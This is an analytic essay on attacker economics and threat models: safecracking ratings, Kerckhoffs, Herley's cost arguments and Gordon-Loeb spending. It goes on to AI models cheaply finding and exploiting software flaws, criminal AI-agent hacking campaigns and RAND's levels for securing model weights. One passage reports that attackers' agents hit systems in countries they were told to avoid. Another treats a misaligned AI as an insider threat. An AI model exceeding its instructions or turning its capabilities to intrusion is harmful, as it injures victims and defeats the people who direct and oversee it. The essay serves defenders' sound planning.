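The ratings also exclude some attacks. UL's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) covers attacks on only the door and front face of an ordinary TL-15 or TL-30 safe. A buyer worried about the sides and back needs a TL-15X6 or TL-30X6, and one who expects cutting torches or explosives needs yet another class. UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), a later edition that UL reaffirmed in 2020, keeps these classes.

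Thirty minutes of protection is enough if the owner makes sure that somebody arrives within that time. In 2002, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* required American drug companies to keep small stocks of the most tightly controlled drugs in a safe or steel cabinet that could withstand 10 "man-minutes" of forced entry and 20 "man-hours" of attempts to work out the combination. (Two burglars working at the same time use up ten man-minutes in five minutes.) The safe also needed an alarm connected to the police or a monitoring station if the quantity and type of drugs made it necessary.

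Blaze (2004), in *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, admired this precision and thought that computer security had nothing like it. Testers work in a laboratory with the best commercial equipment, so a real burglar will usually take longer. Opening a government container rated at zero minutes against forced attack may take an hour in practice. But Blaze also explained that the ratings guarantee less than they seem to, because a tool invented after the test could make the job much quicker. The ratings are useful as approximate minimum times only if tools do not improve, an assumption he called "perhaps tenuous".

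A burglar may also be able to open the safe without cutting through the steel. Most commercial safes have what UL calls a Group 2 lock, which is meant to resist people without special skill. Small imperfections in many of these locks let a practised person find the combination by feel through the dial. Blaze found that this usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, possibly spread over several visits, and leaves little or no evidence. UL's rules allow such a lock on a TL-30 safe. A thicker door on that safe would not block the easiest route in the attack tree for a burglar with the right training.

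### What the enemy already knows

Safe makers have traditionally tried to keep this sort of knowledge within the trade. One manual on opening locks advised readers to destroy it once they had learned its techniques. Most cryptographers take the opposite view, which they trace to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs.

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The system meant equipment such as tables, code books and machines, but not the key, the small piece of secret information that the correspondents agree on and can change. An army has to give its equipment to many people, and even loyal people might lose it in battle. Kerckhoffs recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher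 and used it to help his compatriots recapture two towns.

In its modern form, Kerckhoffs' principle holds that the security of a cipher must depend only on the choice of key, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). They don't have to publish the design. Petitcolas extends the lesson to any security system, which should have as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace. A shop can change a stolen password in a minute, but it might need a year to replace software whose safety depended on nobody understanding it.

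Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* and called it "pessimistic and hence safe". He also thought it realistic in the long run, since the enemy will probably discover the design eventually. Hiding the design often gains very little anyway. For example, if an enemy knows only that a message uses one of three equally likely types of cipher, there are three times as many possibilities to check, but making the key two bits longer would give four times as many.

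Engineers who rely entirely on the key for security have to count the possible keys accurately. A typical safe lock takes three numbers from 0 to 99, but it has fewer than a million effective combinations because the dial doesn't have to be exactly right. One manufacturer also advises owners to avoid combinations that look too regular. Blaze calculated that following this advice on the least precise locks UL allows would leave only 22,330 combinations. A robot dialler can try all the distinct combinations on most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend.

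Kerckhoffs also rejected a bound proposed by other experts, who argued that wartime orders matter for only a few hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy three or four hours to break is good enough. He replied that some messages stay important for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. The experts had also overlooked that an enemy who worked out the key from one message could immediately read every later message in that key. A burglar who opens one safe, by contrast, usually has to start again on the next.

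Kerckhoffs's first requirement was only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, "if not mathematically". He was willing to assume a limit on how much work the enemy could do, but not that the enemy would never capture a code book. This is close to Coral's advice to remove the assumptions you can and check the ones you keep.

### Attackers in research papers

Security researchers also have to choose which attackers to consider, and they sometimes choose badly. Mickens made fun of the attackers in their papers. *Rethinking Realistic Adversaries for Anonymous Communication Systems* (Gallagher, Barradas and Santos, 2023) makes a similar complaint, more carefully, about research on hiding who is talking to whom online.

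Much of this research assumes a "global passive adversary", who can watch all the traffic on a network but cannot interfere with it. Gallagher and colleagues argue that this attacker is too strong, because law, money and international politics make it hard for anyone to watch the whole internet, and too weak, because most real attackers who can watch a connection can also tamper with at least some of its traffic. Other papers assume a "global active adversary", who can both watch and change all the traffic. This attacker is no longer too weak, but is even more unrealistically strong. Researchers who consider only these two attackers may reject a faster or more convenient system that would be good enough against real ones.

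Real surveillance agencies have limits that these models leave out. They need storage for what they collect, and sometimes permission. Of 44,269 requests to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court between 1979 and 2022, the court required changes to 2,068, or about 5 percent. Agencies also depend on foreign partners who may not trust them. For example, if country X asks country Y for data to unmask an anonymous user, and Y suspects that the user is one of its own spies, Y may withhold or alter the data.

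An attacker that sees only some of the traffic isn't necessarily less dangerous than one that sees all of it. An agency that never saw the right person's traffic may match a message to someone else and punish them anyway.

Gallagher and colleagues offer arguments and examples rather than measurements, and they do not yet know how much time or money an agency spends on a typical court request. They also describe cases where researchers assumed limits that turned out not to exist. In a 2004 study of Tor, a network that hides its users by passing their traffic through several relays, researchers assumed that separate network operators would not work together to spy on people. Edward Snowden later leaked documents showing that they did. The researchers also assumed that police would not risk being held to account for obtaining data illegally, but police have often taken that risk. An anonymity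 system that relied on either assumption would have exposed its users to attackers its designers had ruled out.

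## Why are most weak targets never attacked?

Most people and small businesses on the internet never draw an attack tree, and many neglect basic precautions, yet only a small share are harmed in any year. In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asks, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" He suspects the reason is that most attackers work for money, and most of the attacks they could carry out would cost them more than they earned.

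Under the traditional threat model, defenders must block every attack. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts this for systems that need very high assurance but thinks it is wrong for ordinary internet users. He puts their number at about two billion, with far fewer attackers, so they cannot each face a determined attacker of their own. Each attacker has to leave nearly all of them alone, and the economics of crime largely determines which ones.

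### A million dogs' names

Some people use their dog's name as their bank password. Dinei Florêncio and Herley point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name would occasionally get a thief into an account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

Suppose a thief spends $5 worth of time finding out the name of one person's dog, one name in a thousand opens an account, and an open account yields $2,000. The average name is then worth $2, so the thief loses $3 on each. Trying a million people would cost $5 million and bring in $2 million.

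A thousand of those people have terrible passwords, and they are safe mostly because the thief cannot tell them apart from the other 999,000. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-effort" defence. Someone attacking a million users earns the average over all of them, so each careful user makes the attack a little less profitable and protects the careless ones too. Kohnfelder and Garg, at Microsoft, had in mind a weakest-link defence, in which the attacker targets one particular system and can look for its weakest point. The sum-of-effort defence does not protect a user from an attacker who knows them personally, such as a former partner who can guess that the password is the dog's name.

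Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which require work on each victim. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, which reported on a talk by Herley, a criminal who has set up the equipment can send ten million fraudulent emails for hardly more than it costs to send five million.

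If the emails earn one cent per recipient, ten million of them bring in $100,000. A criminal who spends a working day on each victim might reach 250 people in a year, and would have to take $400 from each to earn as much. Attackers who target individuals therefore need victims who are much richer than average, and have to identify them before spending a day on each. Herley concludes that targeted attacks pay only where value is visible and concentrated in a few people.

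Criminals also waste effort on people who look promising and then pay nothing. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats these people as the attacker's false positives. If a swindler spends $20 worth of time on each person who replies, and a real victim pays $1,000, then at least one reply in 50 must come from a real victim for the swindler to break even. An absurd story about a stranded fortune helps because sceptical people don't reply. Herley shows that as potential victims become rarer, the share of them that a swindler can profitably attack falls sharply.

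These arguments depend on what an attacker can gain, which may have little to do with what the victim could lose. Extortion has made many victims worth attacking even though they have little that a thief could resell. A clinic's appointment book, for example, has almost no resale value, but an extortion gang can lock it and demand payment from the clinic, which needs it back quickly.

### One exploit is usually enough

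Attackers also leave most known flaws alone. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of real attacks on only about 5 percent of some 76,000 vulnerabilities. In 2024 the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, put the share at about 6 percent of all published vulnerabilities. Both counts miss unnoticed attacks and predate AI models that can reliably write exploits.

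Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2022) explain the low share in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*. Developing an exploit has a large fixed cost, so an attacker who already has one that works will put off developing another. Their model predicts that mass attackers will usually exploit one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer easy ones and be slow to take up new ones. These predictions held when they checked them against records of about two million attacks.

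Suppose 10,000 shops run the same version of a program, and a gang can make $10 from each shop it breaks into. An exploit that costs $60,000 to develop earns the gang $100,000, a profit of $40,000. A second exploit for the same program would mostly work on shops the gang can already break into. If 1,000 shops then fix the first flaw but not the second, the second exploit would earn only $10,000 more. It isn't worth developing for $60,000, so those 1,000 shops are safe from the gang even though they still have a serious vulnerability.

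Exploits for well-defended devices cost much more. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits for resale to governments, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone. Few iPhone owners are worth that much to a criminal.

### How much should the shop spend?

If attackers stop when an attack no longer pays, defenders can reasonably stop adding defences when more would cost more than they save. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out where that point lies in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002).

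Suppose the shop has a probability v of suffering a breach if it spends nothing more on security, and a breach would cost it L dollars. If it spends z dollars, one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas gives the probability of a breach as

S = v / (αz + 1)

where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The net benefit of spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent:

(v − S)L − z

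The shop should keep spending as long as the next dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. Differentiating shows that the next dollar reduces it by vαL / (αz + 1)², which gets smaller as z grows. Setting this equal to 1 gives the best amount to spend:

z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

If v is 0.6, L is $1 million and α is 0.00001, then vαL is 6, its square root is about 2.449, and the best spend is about $145,000.

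| Spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $50,000 | 40% | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| **$145,000** | **24%** | **$245,000** | **$390,000** |
| $300,000 | 15% | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| $5,900,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $5,910,000 |

At the best level of spending, the shop still has about a 24 percent chance of a breach, and it deliberately accepts that risk. Cutting the chance to 1 percent would cost almost six times as much as the breach itself. With the same L and α, a shop whose chance of a breach was already 10 percent or less would do best to spend nothing more, because any further defence would lose money.

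Gordon and Loeb also proved that, for two broad families of formulas like this one, the best amount to spend never exceeds vL/e, or about 37 percent of the expected loss. The limit here is about $221,000. Other researchers later constructed formulas for which the best amount exceeds this limit, so it is only a rule of thumb.

If a breach cost $100 million instead of $1 million, the best spend would rise to about $2.3 million and the remaining chance of a breach would fall to about 2.4 percent. A loss a hundred times as large justifies only a tenfold cut in the chance of a breach, so the expected loss that the shop accepts grows from $245,000 to $2.4 million. The formula gives no best spend if nobody can put a finite figure on the loss.

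The formula also assumes that the probability of a breach depends only on how much the shop spends, not on how attackers react. A gang that wants this particular shop will look for another way in, like the one that turned to bribery when the shop bought hardware keys, so the money may buy less protection than the formula predicts. A gang that will take any shop may move on to a neighbour, so the money may buy more. Intelligence services that ignore profit may not be deterred by the spending.

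The formula also counts only the shop's own losses. Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could prevent a breach do not bear the loss. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could show that the customer was wrong. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and British banks grew careless. Anderson reported that American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

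By the formula, if $800,000 of the $1 million loss falls on the shop's customers and the shop counts only its own $200,000, its best spend drops from $145,000 to about $9,500, and the chance of a breach rises to 55 percent. That spend is best for the shop, but it ignores the customers' losses. Economics can therefore explain why a business leaves some risk in place without showing that the amount is right.

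### What a search costs now

Cheap AI could weaken this protection by reducing both the fixed cost of developing an exploit and the work an attacker has to do on each victim.

The best public figures on the first cost come from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines over the internet, along with several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but as the researchers point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

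An attacker who finds a flaw must still write an exploit for it, and earlier models were much worse at this. When Anthropic gave its model Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of the protections that normally surround the browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it to work overnight, and had a working exploit by morning. Epoch AI, a research group, checked Anthropic's account against about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and agreed that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits.

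Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked 40 that looked usable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One of the harder exploits, which gives someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. That exploit is worth much less than a way into a stranger's iPhone, so their prices are not directly comparable. But if the gang's second exploit cost $2,000 instead of $60,000, the gang would make a profit of $8,000 on it, and the 1,000 shops that fixed only the first flaw would no longer be safe.

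In several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack because Linux has several layers of defence. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that work mainly through "friction", by making an attack tedious, from hard barriers, which make it impossible without some further flaw. They expect friction to become considerably weaker, since a model doesn't get bored. They do not return to this distinction in their closing advice to defenders, which is mostly to move faster, for example by installing fixes sooner, turning on automatic updates and using AI to sort through alerts.

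Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave roughly 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software first (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). It has since opened the programme, Project Glasswing, to security teams that apply for one of three levels of access (Anthropic, 2026). Restricting one company's model gives defenders some time, but attackers can use other models.

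By November 2026, attackers were using AI to find zero-days themselves. Amazon reported that hackers' AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, had found one in 11 minutes in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images. The American government has told its agencies to install the fix, according to *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). The clinic's assumption that ordinary criminals would not have a zero-day is now much harder to defend.

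### 395 organisations

The second cost is the work on each victim. In the dogs' names example, the thief loses money because each name costs $5 to find. If an AI agent could find one for 50 cents, the thief would make $1.50 on each, or $1.5 million on a million people, even if everyone's passwords stayed just as strong. Similarly, a swindler whose AI can hold a conversation for ten cents needs only one real victim in 10,000 replies, instead of one in 50. Targeted attacks would then start to work like scalable ones, and people would no longer be protected by the cost of researching them.

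Something like this happened to users of PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printers. PaperCut's makers announced two serious flaws in it on 27 August 2026. Four days later, a probably Russian-speaking attacker downloaded the announcement and set AI agents to work on it, according to GreyNoise, a security company that watches attacks through a network of decoy machines. The attacker broke into a real victim's machine just under four hours after starting, much faster than the work-averse attackers of 2022 would have.

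The main campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents, which broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the evening of 2 September, they had entered at least 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries. GreyNoise could name 395 of the organisations affected. Nearly half the systems belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, probably because these are PaperCut's usual customers. One person could hardly have given each system individual attention.

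The attacker had much less success after getting in. According to GreyNoise, the agents collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 systems, but gained full control of the network, including everyone's accounts, at only 12 organisations. Gaining full control took seven minutes at one American high school.

The count of 12 reflects both how strong the defences were and how far the attacker had got through the list. Some of the other organisations' inner defences probably held. Cloudflare's filtering service stopped the attack on at least one intended victim, and GreyNoise says that ordinary hardening still helps. But the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in when GreyNoise last looked.

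The agents also did things the attacker did not want. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, but at least 20 of the 440 systems were in those countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise does not know why. Criminals who care where they attack may find agents hard to control.

An earlier campaign shows more clearly which defences still worked. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) reports that the criminal used no zero-days. Anyone on the internet could reach the firewalls' control pages, which had weak passwords and no second login factor. The criminal had little success against better-defended networks.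 AI had made weak targets easier to find, but a shop with good passwords and a second factor could still expect this attacker to go elsewhere.

Attackers' AI agents can be careless too. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that in October and early November criminals' agents sent requests to Amazon's decoy machines and included their own notes on the attacks they were running, where Moses and his colleagues could read them.

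### Forty-one million open doors

The most alarming flaws of the autumn, a pair in PHP that the press called PHP2Shell, did less damage than many people expected. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and the flaws had been in it for years. In August, an audit paid for by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit them. PHP's maintainers prepared a fix in secret and released it on 21 October, after details leaked.

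Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, relays Moses's comment that nobody knows how the attacker learned of the flaws. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by that night. Amazon argued that attackers no longer leave businesses seven or thirty days to install a critical fix, and that businesses should set their deadlines in hours.

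Most of these attempts failed. The security company Defiant had seen no confirmed break-in on the more than five million websites it protects. Greig (2026) explains in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that most of the publicly available exploits worked only in a laboratory. On real websites, a standard protection stopped them by shuffling where a program stores its code and data in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which locations to target.

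Marcus Hutchins, one of the researchers Greig interviewed, said this protection was not a significant barrier to a successful attack but did hinder mass attacks. Carlini and colleagues had listed a closely related protection among the hard barriers. Whether a defence is a barrier or only friction seems to depend partly on the attacker. A spy who wants to compromise one website can put in the effort to work around the protection, while a criminal who wants to compromise a hundred thousand needs an attack that works on almost all of them.

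This obstacle began to weaken within days. One security company had found a way past the protection by 23 October. Three days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that another company had an unpublished exploit, which its chief executive called production-grade. A researcher had also recorded 35 successful attacks on a decoy, though he had set it up to be easy to attack. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls.

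In the first week, tens of millions of machines had the flaws, but confirmed damage was limited to a small number of targets. Herley would have predicted roughly this before AI. Attackers used an expensive exploit on a few valuable victims and left everyone else alone because nobody had a cheap one. The first week is weak evidence about the following months, because exploits kept getting cheaper.

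### Who gains in the long run?

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders eventually, after a difficult transition. They compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but software makers now routinely use them to find flaws first. An AI that can find a flaw in a finished program can also find it before the program is released. Anthropic sells such AI, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but the argument does not depend on trusting the company.

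Anderson argued the opposite in 2001. An attacker needs to find only one bug that the defender missed, so the defender has to find them all. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and an hour of searching has a one in a billion chance of finding any particular bug. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who searches for ten million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1 percent.

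Now suppose AI multiplies both sides' searching by the same amount, and the defender searches first and fixes everything it finds.

| Searching on both sides | Bugs the defender misses | Missed bugs the attacker can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 990,000 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 905,000 | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 368,000 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 45 | 0.05 |

The attacker does better at first, because the defender still misses most of the bugs. Once the defender can search nearly everything, the attacker has almost nothing left to find. In this example, Anderson is right about one amount of searching, and Carlini and colleagues are right about another. Nobody knows where real software falls in the table, and its place probably differs between Firefox, whose makers can afford extensive searching, and the clinic's login program.

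The formula for the shop's spending gives a similar range of outcomes. If AI doubles the protection that each dollar buys, the best spend falls to about $123,000 and the chance of a breach falls to 17 percent. If AI helps attackers so much that each dollar buys only a fifth of the protection it used to, the best spend also falls, to about $48,000, but the chance of a breach is 55 percent.

The hopeful bottom row of the bug table also depends on software makers fixing bugs as fast as they are found. In April, they had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because people had to check each report before sending it. Programmers also keep adding new bugs, although AI might catch more of those early. And searching code won't stop attacks that trick people, such as a caller persuading a receptionist to reset a password.

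Finally, owners have to install the fixes. The day after PHP's maintainers released their fix, about one million PHP services on the internet were running a fixed version, and more than 41 million were not.

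## What do defenders do about attackers they cannot stop?

Most criminals leave a target alone when attacking it would cost more than it pays, but an intelligence service that wants access to a particular network will not switch to an easier target. The US Department of Defense faces attackers of this kind. In 2013 a group of outside experts told the department that it could not keep such attackers out of all its systems, and that it should prepare to fight with some of those systems compromised.

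A Defense Science Board task force heard more than 50 briefings in 18 months and concluded in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that protecting every military system from the most advanced attacks was "neither feasible nor affordable". The board only advises the Department of Defense, so this was not necessarily official policy.

The department was also losing to much weaker attackers. Its red teams, which play the enemy in exercises, used attack tools that anyone could download. Small teams did so much damage in a short time that the organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the intrusion to leave the troops enough to practise with.

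### Sixteen typewriters

The task force sorted attackers into six tiers and proposed a different response to each pair.

| Tiers | What the attackers can do | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Exploit known flaws, with other people's tools (I) or their own (II) | Good routine defences, or "hygiene" |
| III and IV | Find and exploit unknown flaws, with larger and better organised teams in tier IV | Better defences, plus consequence management |
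| V and VI | Spend years and billions of dollars creating new flaws (V), and combine this with spies and military power in many operations at once (VI) | Deterrence, plus a small protected force |

Attackers in the first four tiers depend on flaws left by accident. Those in the top two can put flaws into a product while a company is designing, making or delivering it. The task force thought only a few countries could do this, such as the United States, China and Russia.

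Its main example is from the Cold War. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM typewriters that Soviet agents had modified ended up in the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The agents had replaced a metal bar in each one with a lookalike that sent nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post, using parts of the typewriter as an antenna. Encrypting the finished documents would not have helped, because the device recorded the text as somebody typed it.

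The Americans found out only because another country's intelligence service tipped them off. Even then, they needed several months to recover the machines and find the device. About 25 engineers from the National Security Agency worked on the problem six days a week. When X-rays showed something odd, they debated whether IBM had simply added memory circuits.

A modern attacker could do something similar with a computer chip that works normally until it receives a particular input. By 2013, complex chips had more than two billion transistors, and testing one completely would have taken years. The Defense Science Board also pointed out that tests can reveal weaknesses but never prove a system secure, so it advised the department to aim for "good enough".

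Top-tier attackers avoid such methods when they can. They start with the simplest technique that will work, partly to hide among ordinary intruders and partly to keep their best techniques secret. Routine defences therefore help somewhat even against them. If a department has fixed its known flaws, a foreign agency has to take more time and risk exposing a technique it wants to keep secret.

### Twenty aircraft

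For the bottom tiers, the task force recommended minimum standards for every network, similar to building codes, with regular audits and penalties for violations. It estimated that better defences against low- and mid-tier attackers would cost less than $50 million a year. For the middle tiers, it added consequence management, or limiting the damage from a successful attack and recovering from it.

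Neither would be enough against the top tiers, so the task force proposed protecting a small part of the armed forces extremely well. The Air Force might pick 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds, keep them separate from the rest, and give them no other duties. The protected force might also include submarines with long-range cruise missiles, and it would have its own communications. Protecting this force and the country's nuclear weapons would cost more than $500 million a year.

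These 20 aircraft would normally be slightly less capable than the others, because they would be cut off from the networks that give American forces much of their advantage. But they would be far more capable under a serious cyber attack, because they would still work. An enemy might decide not to attack if it knew that some American weapons would survive and could be used to retaliate.

The task force applied something close to a worst-case standard to a few systems so that it could relax the standard for the rest. This saves money only if the department keeps the list short. The task force warned that trying to protect all conventional forces this way would overwhelm the department's budget, managers and technical staff.

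### Attackers with something to lose

The protected force exists to support deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening a response. The Defense Science Board believed that deterrence would keep working "only because" the most capable attackers were "limited to a few state actors who have much to hold at risk", and because the United States could identify who was behind a catastrophic attack.

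Identifying an attacker, known as attribution, can be slow and difficult after a single intrusion. The task force expected it to be easier after an attack large enough to threaten the country, because such an attack would need a lot of planning and several routes in, and would usually leave clues. A long campaign would also give intelligence agencies time to investigate. This is plausible, but no country had yet suffered an attack on that scale.

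It also accepted that threats would not deter everybody. Terrorist organisations and lone attackers may not care about retaliation, so the department has to keep them out with ordinary defences. The plan works because attackers who cannot be deterred are relatively weak, and those who cannot be kept out have cities, armies and governments to lose. It would fail against an attacker who was both highly capable and indifferent to retaliation.

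Deterrence has done much less to prevent spying. The task force wrote that foreign intruders had been "sometimes detected, sometimes deflected, but almost never deterred". Few governments would start a war over stolen documents, and their rivals know this.

RAND, an American research organisation, made the same concession a decade later in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of critical infrastructure in the United States. RAND also judged that standard industry methods and off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

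### Five levels for a stolen model

RAND asked how to protect the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Much of the military plan doesn't apply here. Copying the weights is spying, which threats have rarely prevented, and restoring a backup doesn't make stolen weights secret again. Developers therefore have to rely more on keeping thieves out.

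RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each for a more capable kind of attacker than the last. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
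| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The figures listed for SL3 don't fit insiders, who have less money and skill than a gang but may be senior researchers with access to the most sensitive files. RAND put insiders and gangs at the same level because stopping either takes about the same investment, although the measures differ.

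RAND is more cautious about its top level, SL5, than about SL4. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations.

Attackers can reuse an exploit, so the budgets are not the price of a single attack. In RAND's example, someone estimates that an exploit for taking over the Chrome browser costs $500,000. A state that uses it in 50 operations pays an average of $10,000 for each, and the next one costs almost nothing extra unless somebody notices. A defender who writes $500,000 on that branch of an attack tree would feel much safer than they are.

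RAND interviewed about 30 experts, who mostly agreed about weaker attackers but not about stronger ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Public evidence cannot easily settle this. Many of the national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

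According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's study, said that even a national crash programme to build AI would need SL5 only if it faced a highly capable rival with its own AI project, such as China. But RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", even for those who do face such a rival.

### Making theft slow

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants leading AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding that they need it. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and more secure chips. The draft uses RAND's definition of the most capable attacker, which has about 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and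 skills years ahead of public research.

Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility and running only software the developer had tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, which should prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail.

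If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about six months, which gives the developer many more chances to notice. The developer then has to assume only that it will catch an intruder within a few months, rather than that nobody will get in. These speeds are illustrative, and a thief who could compress the weights would need less time.

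The limit also inconveniences the developer. Anyone who needs to move more data than the limit allows has to carry the data to the other site on an encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might make it infeasible to train one model at several sites at once.

Slow connections do little to protect research ideas. A kilobyte of code, which may be enough to describe a valuable technique, would cross the one-megabit connection in less than a hundredth of a second. An employee could also remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such ideas, and the experts they consulted worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know all of it.

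People are also one of the biggest unsolved problems in the SL5 draft. It requires stricter vetting for more sensitive jobs and two people to do the most sensitive work together, but it leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in a talk that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which employs many foreign researchers, and that the strict separation of information usual in government would slow research too much (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Few engineers want to move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

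Thiergart and colleagues also do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a leading state, or reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. Training data has to enter the isolated network somehow, and Stuxnet entered isolated networks on USB sticks. They also treat a misaligned AI as a kind of insider, but have not yet included any measures designed specifically for it.

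RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) avoids some of these problems by limiting what the system does. It describes a data centre that runs finished models but does not train new ones. The designers divide it into strictly separate parts, use data diodes to let data through in only one direction, and use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of critical components meet their specifications. RAND says developers could build such a centre today with proven technology, and that it would meet SL5.

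This is a big change from "currently not possible", but the centre would have fixed software, few connections and tight restrictions on who could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it would not suit general use. Like the 20 aircraft, it would gain protection by giving up most of what makes the ordinary version convenient. RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so its confidence comes from the parts and the plan rather than from attempts to break into a finished centre.

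In July 2026, the American standards agency NIST put both the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a workshop about AI data centres (NIST 2026). The same month, it published its own draft guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), with a threat analysis and some basic recommendations.

### Which attackers do AI developers plan for?

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were well behind. This was her personal impression, since developers did not publish their levels, and it is now a year and a half old.

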